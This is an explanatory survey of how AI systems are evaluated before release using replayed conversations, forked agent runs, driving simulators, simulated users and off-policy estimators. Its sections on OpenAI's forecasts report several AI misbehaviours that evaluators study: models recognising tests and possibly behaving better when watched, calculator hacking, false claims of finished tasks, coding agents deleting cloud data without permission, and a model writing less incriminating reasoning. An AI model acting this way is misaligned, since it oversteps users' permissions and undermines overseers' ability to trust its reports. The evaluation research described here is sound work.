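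Comparing the rates directly is a better check. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's runs with the same model, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because the same model will often take the same actions, and the recording contains their results. The recording helps much less when a new model takes different actions, which may well be how new kinds of misbehaviour begin.

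### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests.

| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
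| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests were mostly recognizable by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the second copy misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

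All three signs were somewhat rarer in the replay than in real use. One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which apparently happens less often in a replay without simulated tools. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a replay with fewer of them could also make a model look safer than it is.

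The table doesn't quite establish OpenAI's stronger claim that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. The second copy had to say whether a conversation was a test, not whether it was a replay, and it could label replayed and real conversations as tests equally often even if they differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate has to continue an older model's and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

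### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so they can't repeat the study or check its figures. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. This public collection contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats released.

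GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting misbehavior rates differed from those in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

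A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extends the comparison to five models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real ones was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell whether a problem affects roughly one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but couldn't reliably detect that it had doubled.

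The errors were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that typically arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task, both of which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in ChatGPT. Old conversations can evidently bring out a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

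Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a grader shown only a confident answer can't detect the model's uncertainty.

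Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any kind of misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these models were almost the same (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches behaviour in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily with requests, which would affect both tests.

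### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs exactly that often, 200,000 replays have a 37% chance of containing no case. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest that in future versions, testers could replay risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. If testers made one kind of conversation 100 times as common in the sample, they would count each failure in it as one hundredth of a case. They would need to know which conversations are risky, and the method can't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability if no old conversation calls for that ability.

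The auditor also has to notice a new kind of failure when it appears. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after its release found no new type of misalignment, so the team concluded that any such type occurred in at most about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. But this conclusion depends on the auditor finding every type that appears at least 10 times. The evidence that it can is one success, in finding calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a fairly common failure that the team already knew about.

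### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, about 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task, and no calculator hacking. Some of the smaller changes may not be real, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold that lets through up to one in ten chance differences and did not correct for testing many categories.

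OpenAI improved the method by comparing two simulations, one in which GPT-5.6 Sol replied to GPT-5.5's recorded conversations and one in which GPT-5.5 did. If the replay makes some behaviour half as common for both models, the error cancels when one rate is divided by the other. It won't cancel if the replay affects the two models differently, as it might if only one of them misuses a particular tool.

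OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic to measure the environment error before the new release. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be sampling noise.

The same card should have been a chance to check OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes that it couldn't do this fairly because it had since changed its simulation too much. To check its forecasts, a company would have to keep the old version of its measuring software running until the outcomes arrive, even after building a better one.

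For coding agents within the company, OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. OpenAI reported that monitoring showed increases of roughly similar size when employees used the model. In the test of telling real runs from simulated ones, the judge picked the simulated run as the real one 42% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 49.5% because the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

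OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the grader relied on the chain of thought, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the drop might have occurred because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

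The news site Transformer raises a related concern, that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and might be behaving well to pass its tests. Replayed tasks should give it fewer clues than invented ones. But the figures on how rarely a model recognizes a replay as a test come from GPT-5.2, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

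## Continuing a run after the first changed action

A regenerated reply shows what the tested policy does at one point in a recording. To see what happens afterwards, the tester has to continue the run, but the recording may no longer apply. Suppose a coding agent changed line 40 of a file and ran the program's tests, and the log contains the resulting error message. If a new model changes line 60 instead, the recorded message is about a different version of the program. Every later action in the log was a response to that message or to something that followed from it, so one changed action can invalidate the rest of the log.

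Some changes are harmless. For example, if the new model reads an extra file and then changes line 40 as before, the recorded message is still correct. A tester therefore needs to know how soon a typical recording stops being valid and how much this affects the result.

The easiest option is to keep the recorded future and accept the errors. If the environment is software, the tester can instead recreate its state at a chosen point and let the tested policy act from there, which is called *branching*. The tester can't return people, such as drivers or customers, to an earlier state, so needs a model of how they would react.

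### Forking a coding agent's run

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly recordings of coding agents become invalid. It studied routers, programs that send each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. A router inside an agent may switch models partway through a task. Developers usually evaluate routers on logged outputs, which assumes that a model's recorded performance still applies when that model takes over another's unfinished work.

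The agents had to fix faults in real software from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in at most 50 steps. Gonuguntla used two models from the Qwen3 family, a small one with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 14 billion. The procedure was as follows:

1. One model works on the task until it stops. This is the base run.
2. The software chooses two fork points, at 30% and 70% of the length of the base run.
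3. At each fork point, it starts a fresh copy of the project and repeats the recorded commands up to there.
4. In the swap branch, the other model receives the conversation so far and continues to the end.
5. In the control branch, the original model does the same.

The rebuilding worked almost perfectly. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same success or error code as in the base run.

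The control branches are necessary because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. The small model departed from its base run in over 90% of the control branches, and the large model in about half. Both models ran at temperature 0, a setting in which they always choose the most probable next word. In theory, each control should therefore have matched its base run, but the output can also depend on how the server groups and processes its calculations.

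The table shows the share of the base run's remaining actions that came before the first difference. The recording would still have been valid only for these actions.

| Switch | Fork point | Still valid, same model | Still valid, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large to small | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

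After an early swap, a replayed recording is therefore wrong for more than 90% of what follows. In the first row, though, 73% of the recording was invalid even when the small model continued its own work from the early fork. Without this control, a tester would have blamed the large model for a loss that came mostly from the small model's own variability. When the swap went in the other direction, it was the main cause of the loss.

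About three quarters of the early swaps changed the first command after the fork, compared with 35% of the controls for the small model and 6% for the large one. But these figures count any difference in a command's text, and two models may list the same folder with slightly different commands. The controls don't fully correct for this, because a model that continues its own run also keeps its own way of writing commands. The swaps therefore probably damaged the recordings less than the table suggests.

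The evidence about final results is much weaker. Five of the 358 swap branches ended differently from their base run, either solving a task it had failed or failing one it had solved. None of the 359 controls did. But the five come from only three tasks. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change a result, the changes on all three tasks would still occur only in swap branches about one time in eight.

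Gonuguntla also tested what a replay would have predicted. For each switch, the prediction was the recorded result of the model that took over, from a run in which it had worked on the same task alone. These predictions were correct in 97% to 100% of cases, but that means little because nearly every run failed. Replay made five errors in 356 predictions. It predicted two successes that didn't happen and missed all three that did. Always predicting failure would have produced only three errors. In the three successes that replay missed, the large model finished a task that it had failed when it worked alone from the start, so its own recording couldn't have revealed the success.

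This is a small workshop study by one author, with one agent program and 30 tasks in each set of runs. Both models were *quantised*, meaning that their parameters were stored with reduced precision to save memory, but they used different number formats, so the comparison between small and large models also reflects that difference. The models solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks. The finding that recordings soon become invalid is well supported for these models, but the five wrong predictions are only weak evidence. Gonuguntla doesn't claim to have shown that replay would rank routers wrongly, and two much stronger models might agree with each other more often.

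Branching also leaves everything before the fork shaped by the old model, as the prefixes were in OpenAI's replayed conversations. Forking earlier reduces this influence but leaves more of the run to execute. Branching also requires an environment that software can rebuild, so for live services the tester would need simulated tools like those OpenAI tried with Codex.

### Traffic that cannot brake for the tested car

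*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes two kinds of traffic that testers can choose between in the driving simulator nuPlan. In one, every vehicle repeats its recorded path. In the other, vehicles react to the tested car according to a fixed rule, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because the developers considered them too uncooperative to model.

Testing against recorded traffic can penalise a cautious policy. Suppose the human driver held a steady 15 m/s with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. The tested policy notices a child near the kerb and brakes at 2 m/s². After t seconds, it is t² metres behind the human driver's recorded position. The recorded car behind doesn't slow down, so it hits the tested car after √30, or about 5.5, seconds. A simple collision count would record this as a failure, although a real driver in the car behind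 would have braked.

The rule for reactive traffic is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, or IDM, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is ahead in its lane. In its usual form,

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a chosen time T, and an extra margin when the gap is closing. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road, the vehicle accelerates until v reaches v₀. When the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap, the last term exceeds 1 and the vehicle brakes.

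For example, the car behind the tested policy might have v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². With a gap of 30 m and equal speeds, the desired gap is 24.5 m and the acceleration is 1 − 0.32 − 0.67, which is nearly zero. If the gap shrinks to 26 m and is closing at 4 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 46 m and the car brakes at 2.4 m/s², avoiding the collision that occurs in the recorded version.

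Vehicles simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follow the centre of their lane and react only to what is in front of them. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) warns that this can make traffic behave unnaturally. A human driver who sees someone waiting to merge may slow down or change lanes to make room, but an IDM vehicle stays in its lane and slows for the other car only once it is in front.

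*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a diffusion model that learned from recorded traffic. The model predicts paths instead of pictures, and updates them ten times a second as the tested car moves. To save computing time and limit the build-up of errors, it controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car. The rest repeat their recorded paths.

Any of these choices can distort a score in either direction.

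| Traffic | How a policy can look worse | How a policy can look better |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A car behind hits it when it brakes earlier than the human did | A car that made room for the human makes room again, however badly the policy merges |
| IDM | Nobody makes room at a merge or junction | Nobody swerves or cuts in, and the car behind reliably brakes |
| Learned | Small errors build up until a simulated car drifts into its path | Simulated drivers trained on recordings with few crashes may avoid every collision for it |

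The choice between recorded and IDM traffic affects published results. In *CaRL* (2025), a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 90 out of 100 with recorded traffic and 83 with IDM traffic, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored over 92 with both. Changing only the other drivers therefore widened a small gap between the planners into a large one. One explanation in *CaRL* is that planners trained by imitation have only seen traffic that follows the recording.

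Peng and colleagues found the reverse for PDM-Closed, whose score on nuPlan's hard scenes fell from 75.19 with IDM traffic to 67.33 with learned traffic. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to plan its own speed, so it may have been better suited to traffic that follows the same rule.

The simulated car also repeated the human driver's recorded path, scoring 75.86 with IDM traffic and 94.25 with learned traffic. The IDM score is lower because a car on a fixed path can't avoid an IDM vehicle that is somewhere the real one never was, not because the human drove badly. The result shows that learned traffic stays closer to what really happened, partly because many of its vehicles are still recorded ones.

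The learned model also produced a distribution of times to collision much closer to the recorded one than the IDM did. However, the recorded drivers were reacting to a human. If the tested policy stops for no reason on a motorway, the learned model's training data will contain few examples of how people respond to that, and its resemblance to ordinary traffic is weak evidence that its response is right.

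### Thirteen futures from one decision

In a simulator, a tester can also try several actions from the same situation and record what follows each one. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) presents a dataset built this way in CARLA. An automated expert first drives a complete route, and the researchers find the moment just before it makes a manoeuvre that matters for safety, such as avoiding a blocked lane. They then rerun the route twelve times, making the car accelerate straight ahead, brake, steer left or steer right at that moment, with three strengths for each action. After 2.5 seconds, the expert takes over again. Together with the expert's original drive, this gives 13 futures for each of 606 decision points.

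If a policy chooses one of the 13 actions, the tester can look up the result instead of estimating it. The design also comes close to measuring u in the bound of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, which is the cost that one wrong action adds if the expert takes over afterwards. But the six outcomes that Khanzada and colleagues validated, such as the smallest distance to another road user, cover only the 2.5 seconds of the changed action and leave out the recovery.

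The 13 futures don't start from exactly the same state. The researchers didn't save a snapshot at the decision point, so the simulator reruns each route from the beginning with the same settings and random seed. Other cars may therefore be in slightly different places before the action begins. Khanzada and colleagues set limits based on the differences typical in the training data and discarded sets in which a rerun exceeded them, so ordinary mismatches remain. In the test data, 94.6% of the reruns passed, short of the 98% target. More reassuringly, classifiers given only the driving before the decision did no better than chance at predicting which action would follow.

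The filtering removed most of the original 2,467 decision points, because some of the 13 drives were missing or the car hadn't carried out the action as specified. Only nine of the original 38 types of scenario remain. Every decision point is also one where the expert made a recognisable manoeuvre, so situations in which the expert missed a danger are probably rare in the data. A policy's average over BranchDrive is therefore not an estimate of its average on the road.

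Khanzada and colleagues, unlike Gonuguntla, didn't repeat the original action to see how much the outcome varies by itself. They trained a model to choose among the 13 actions. Its choices scored better overall than always following the expert, but they brought the car an average of 3.3 cm closer to other road users. Without repeated runs of the expert's action, the team couldn't tell whether that difference was larger than the normal variation.

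### Correct earlier turns

Testers can use recorded conversations much like recorded traffic. The tester has the model write the next turn after a recorded prefix, as OpenAI did, but repeats this at every turn of the same conversation.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test how well models call functions, for example to book a flight or look up an employee's remaining holiday. People wrote 109 conversations by playing both the user and the assistant. At each turn, the model receives a history in which every previous call and reply is correct.

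Alkhouli and colleagues warn that supplying the correct history can artificially inflate scores for later turns. That history contains worked examples of the model's task, so the model can copy their style or learn which call usually follows which. Like OpenAI's prefixes, the history also lacks the model's own earlier mistakes. One of the tested models, Llama 3.1 405B, seemed to do better in longer conversations, and they suggest this effect as a possible reason. They didn't measure the effect, which would have required letting the same models continue from their own earlier turns. The group of longest conversations, those with more than ten user turns, also contains only 25 examples.

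The method resembles the nuScenes tests in which a planner received the speed of a human driver who had been watching the road. It inflates averages over single turns, but it does less harm if the tester counts a conversation as successful only when every turn matches the reference. A conversation with an early mistake has then already failed, so it doesn't matter how the model would have continued.

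Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, give a reason to expect early mistakes to linger. They studied conversations in which a user states a value, such as a price range, and later changes it. The old value often still influenced what the eight models did several turns later. But in these conversations the users had changed their minds, and a model's own errors may not persist in the same way.

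### How well simulated users predict real ones

A tester can replace the recorded user messages with a second language model that plays the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, this model gets a written instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and replies to whatever the agent says. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

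In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

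The simulated users were easier to deal with than the people. For instance, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of the people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it. A task can't test whether the agent asks for the number if the user has already given it.

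Training a model to imitate people doesn't guarantee a realistic simulator. The agent succeeded less often with four models that their developers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions poorly, not because they were realistically difficult. They also rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found. Some of its habits moved closer to those of people, but the match between simulated and real success rates got worse.

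The errors can also cancel across tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shopping tasks of τ-bench. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is as large as many differences between competing agents. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

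The human figure of 63.6% also has weaknesses. The participants were paid to play a role and had no real flight at stake. They often disagreed with the scoring program, judging 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. The comparison shows that simulated and real users produce different scores under the same rule, but neither score measures how often a customer would be satisfied.

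### Simulating a particular kind of user

Testers often want to simulate a specific kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated while booking a flight. A common method is to have a language model read complete recorded conversations and label each one, for example "the user becomes frustrated", then train a simulator to write user messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the simulated user's behavior depend on the old agent in the recordings. If people became frustrated because the old agent gave useless answers, a simulator given that label will complain about a new agent even when its answers are perfect.

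They illustrate the error with a shop. When an agent recommends item 1, users buy it 80% of the time; when it recommends item 0, they buy it 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each item half the time, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator learned from these conversations, each labelled "buys" or "doesn't buy". A new agent always recommends item 1, and its true success rate is 80%. But the test still draws the two labels equally often, and the simulated user acts according to the label whatever the agent recommends, so the measured success rate stays at 50%. An agent that always recommended item 0 would also get 50%, although only 20% of real users would buy.

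The mismatch can grow with every turn of a long conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of the weights needed to correct the simulated messages grows geometrically with the number of turns. This is related to the collapse of importance weights over long runs. As a rough check, they measured the variance across conversations in the total number of words users wrote. With the standard simulator and agents not used in its training, this variance was 1.8 times the real figure in conversations of two turns and 7.2 times in those of six or more.

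They propose three remedies:

- Use only traits that the user had before the conversation, such as little patience, and let frustration arise or not according to what the agent does.
- Have the simulator update the user's mood and aims at every turn, based only on what has happened so far.
- Tell the simulator what instructions the tested agent has, so that it can learn how users respond to different kinds of agent.

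Updating the user's state at every turn reduced the variance in the longest conversations from 7.2 to 1.4 times the real figure, and adding the agent's instructions reduced it further to 1.1. With an unfamiliar, very terse shopping agent, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, compared with 25.4 for the standard simulator and 11.8 for the improved one.

These results come from conversations about shoes, and the improvement was less complete on WildChat. There, 48% of real users refined their request step by step, compared with 30% of simulated users with updated states and 29% of those with the standard labels. The simulator with updated states also left fewer tasks unresolved than real users did (77% compared with 85%), so it could still make an agent look too successful. The main experiments compare how users write and behave, but they don't test whether an agent succeeds as often with the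 improved simulator as it does with people, which a tester would need to know before a release.

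## Estimating the outcomes of actions that were not recorded

Simulating a user requires generating a whole conversation, but a shop's or hospital's records are often missing much less. The log describes each visitor or patient, and a new policy would have applied to the same people. The log doesn't show what would have happened if the shop had displayed another item or the doctor had prescribed another dose. Estimating a policy's average result from such a log is called *off-policy evaluation*.

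### Importance weighting

Suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two items. The old recommender chose at random, with a 90% chance of item A and a 10% chance of item B. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 saw A and 90 of them clicked, while 100 saw B and 20 clicked. A new recommender would show A to 20% of visitors and B to 80%. If the click rates stay at 10% and 20%, it will get clicks from 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 18% of visitors.

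Importance weighting obtains this figure directly from the log. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x, π₀(a|x) the probability that the recording policy takes action a there, π(a|x) the same probability for the tested policy, and r(x,a) the average outcome. The tested policy's value is

V = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] r(x,a).

The second form is an average over cases that the recording policy produced, so a tester can estimate it from N recorded cases:

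V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ).

In the shop, a visitor who saw A has a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222, and one who saw B has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The estimate is (90 × 0.222 + 20 × 8)/1,000 = 18%. The proximity weights in pseudo-simulation depend only on distance and, unlike these weights, don't give the right answer on average.

The method requires coverage, meaning that π₀(a|x) must be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. If the old recommender had always shown A, the log would contain no data on B, and the formula would give 0.2 × 0.10 = 2%. The problem would be visible in the weights, which average about 1 when coverage is complete but would average 0.2 here. Some testers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which reduces noise but hides this sign of incomplete coverage. In this example they would get 10%, which is A's click rate.

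The tester also needs to know π₀. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that many systems can't log these probabilities, for instance because they mix learned models with hand-written business rules. The tester then has to estimate them from the log, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the weights.

### Effective sample size

Only 100 of the 1,000 visitors saw B, yet they contribute 16 of the 18 percentage points in the estimate. A few more or fewer clicks among them would change it a lot. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information:

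ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is N. In the shop example, it is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155, so the log is roughly as informative about the new recommender as data from 155 visitors who had used it.

Testers often cap large weights to reduce noise, but this biases the estimate. A cap of 4 would lower the shop's estimate from 18% to 10%. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) choose the cap, or a different estimator, by repeatedly setting aside part of the log. They compute an unbiased estimate on that part and select the method whose estimate is closest to it. This can't reveal a gap in coverage, because an action missing from the log is also missing from the part set aside.

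Long runs are much harder to evaluate because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. When weights average 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is about the number of runs divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose the steps are independent and each has a mean squared weight of 1.1. For 50-step runs, the mean squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so 10,000 runs have an ESS of about 85. For 100-step runs, the ESS is less than 1.

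Fairly similar policies can produce a mean squared weight of 1.1, for example if the recording policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin and the tested policy chooses one of them 66% of the time. If outcomes occur throughout the sequence, the tester can weight each one using only the steps that led up to it. This helps with early outcomes but not with a final outcome, such as whether a patient survives.

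### Doubly robust estimates

Another approach, the *direct method*, fits a model f(x,a) that predicts the outcome of every action, then averages its predictions over the actions that the tested policy would take. It has no large weights, but errors in the model carry over into the estimate. If the shop's model correctly predicts a click rate of 10% for A but 15% instead of 20% for B, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 14%, when the correct value is 18%.

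A *doubly robust* estimate adds a weighted correction based on the model's errors in the recorded cases:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) f(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − f(xᵢ,aᵢ))].

For B, the average error is 5 percentage points, the weight is 8, and a tenth of visitors saw it, so the correction is 0.1 × 8 × 0.05 = 4 points. The total is 18% again. With coverage, the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is correct. It is also usually less noisy than plain weighting, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. Without coverage, the missing action has no recorded errors, so its estimate is the model's prediction with no correction.

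### Asking experts what would have happened

Reweighting a hospital's records can't show how well a drug works if the hospital has never prescribed it, but its doctors may have an opinion. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking experts what would have happened to a recorded patient under a different treatment, and call the answers *counterfactual annotations*. The experts can give these without knowing which policy is being tested, which makes it harder for them to favour it.

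Adding an annotation to the data as another patient can give a wrong result even when the annotation is correct. Tang and Wiens show this with two equally common kinds of patient. Whatever the treatment, patients of kind 1 have an outcome of 1 and patients of kind 2 have an outcome of 0, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The record contains one patient of each kind, both given treatment U. An expert correctly states that the kind 1 patient would also have had an outcome of 1 under treatment D.

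The tester wants to evaluate a policy that gives D to kind 1 and U to kind 2. Adding the annotation as a third patient makes it appear that kind 1 received U and D equally often. The weights are therefore 0 for the real patient of kind 1, 2 for the annotated one and 1 for the patient of kind 2. The estimate is (0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3 = 2/3, which is too high because kind 1 now makes up two thirds of the data. This is a placement error, and it occurs even though the annotation has no realism error.

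To avoid it, Tang and Wiens make the real outcome and its annotations share a total weight of 1, so each patient still counts once. Half of the first patient's weight could go to the real outcome and half to the annotation. The importance weights then use the probability that the data contain information about an action, whether from a real outcome or an annotation. For the first patient, this gives 0.5 × (0/0.5) × 1 + 0.5 × (1/0.5) × 1 = 1. The second patient contributes 0, so the average is 0.5, which is correct.

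If experts annotate every alternative and the weight is shared equally, the tester no longer has to divide by small probabilities. The tester multiplies each real or annotated outcome by the probability that the tested policy would take the corresponding action, then adds up the results. However, for 1,000 runs of 20 steps with five possible actions at each step, the experts would have to supply 80,000 annotations.

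### Wrong and missing annotations

Errors in the annotations affect the estimate in proportion to the share of information about an action that comes from experts. For a drug that no recorded patient received, that share is 100%, so if doctors overrate the drug by 0.1 on average and the policy prescribes it to everyone, the estimate is 0.1 too high. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to average out.

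If the tested policy would take an action that has neither a real outcome nor an annotation, the estimate leaves out that action's contribution, as ordinary importance weighting does. Missing annotations can also make the estimate noisier, because it then puts all the weight on the real outcome for some patients but splits it between the real outcome and the annotations for others. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the available annotations to predict the missing ones.

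Estimation is also harder when treatment takes several steps, because the expert has to estimate the patient's total future outcome if one action changes now and the tested policy makes every later decision. A doctor would more naturally imagine that the usual care continues afterwards. Tang and Wiens try to correct for this by using the recorded data to build a rough model of how patients respond, then estimating how much outcomes differ between the tested policy and usual care.

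A test of the method used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The test compared the estimates with the policies' true values on 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 runs each. The last column shows how often a method's estimates correctly showed whether a policy was at least as good as the recording policy.

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation | Correct judgements |
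|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 | 76.5% |
| Perfect annotations, added as new runs | 0.128 | 0.089 | 50.0% |
| Perfect annotations, shared weights | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Annotations that assume usual care, shared weights | 0.070 | 0.961 | 86.8% |
| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 0.979 | 90.1% |

Adding perfect annotations as new runs was worse than using no annotations. With shared weights, even annotations about the wrong future improved the results, but the method still approved 22% of the policies that were worse than the recording policy. The correction reduced this to 4%. Sharing the weights also raised the average effective sample size from 77 to 994 runs.

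All of these annotations came from the simulator, not from doctors. Tang and Wiens added random noise to them with a standard deviation of 1, on outcomes between −1 and 1, and the results were only slightly worse. But doctors may share a mistaken belief about a rare treatment, and averaging more of their opinions wouldn't correct it. The experiment shows that the weighting works, but not that doctors can supply good enough annotations.

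### Using annotations only in the model

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that imperfect annotations can be worse than none. In the shop example, suppose experts correctly estimate A's click rate at 10% but estimate B's at 30% instead of 20%. Equal sharing with a full set of annotations would give an estimate of 25.2%, while ordinary weighting of the log gives 18%.

Mandyam and colleagues compare three ways of adding annotations to a doubly robust estimate, and recommend using them only to fit the model f. The correction then uses only real outcomes. If the shop's model uses the experts' 30%, it predicts 26% overall. Recorded visitors clicked on B 10 points less often than predicted, so the correction is −0.1 × 8 × 0.10 = −8 points, and the estimate returns to 18%. In experiments that included real hospital records, this option performed best when the annotations or the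 model were wrong.

However, this protection requires recorded data that covers the action. If the old recommender had never shown B, there would be no clicks to correct the experts, and the estimate would stay at 26%. Annotations are most useful for actions that nobody has tried, but those actions have no recorded outcomes that a tester could use to detect an expert's error.

### Collecting a little more data

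Where a trial is safe, the tester can collect some real outcomes instead of opinions. Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, work out which actions to try. They run a second policy, π₂, for a short time and pool its data with the old log. If a share α of the pooled data comes from π₂, the weight of each outcome is

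w = π(a|x)/[(1 − α)π₀(a|x) + απ₂(a|x)].

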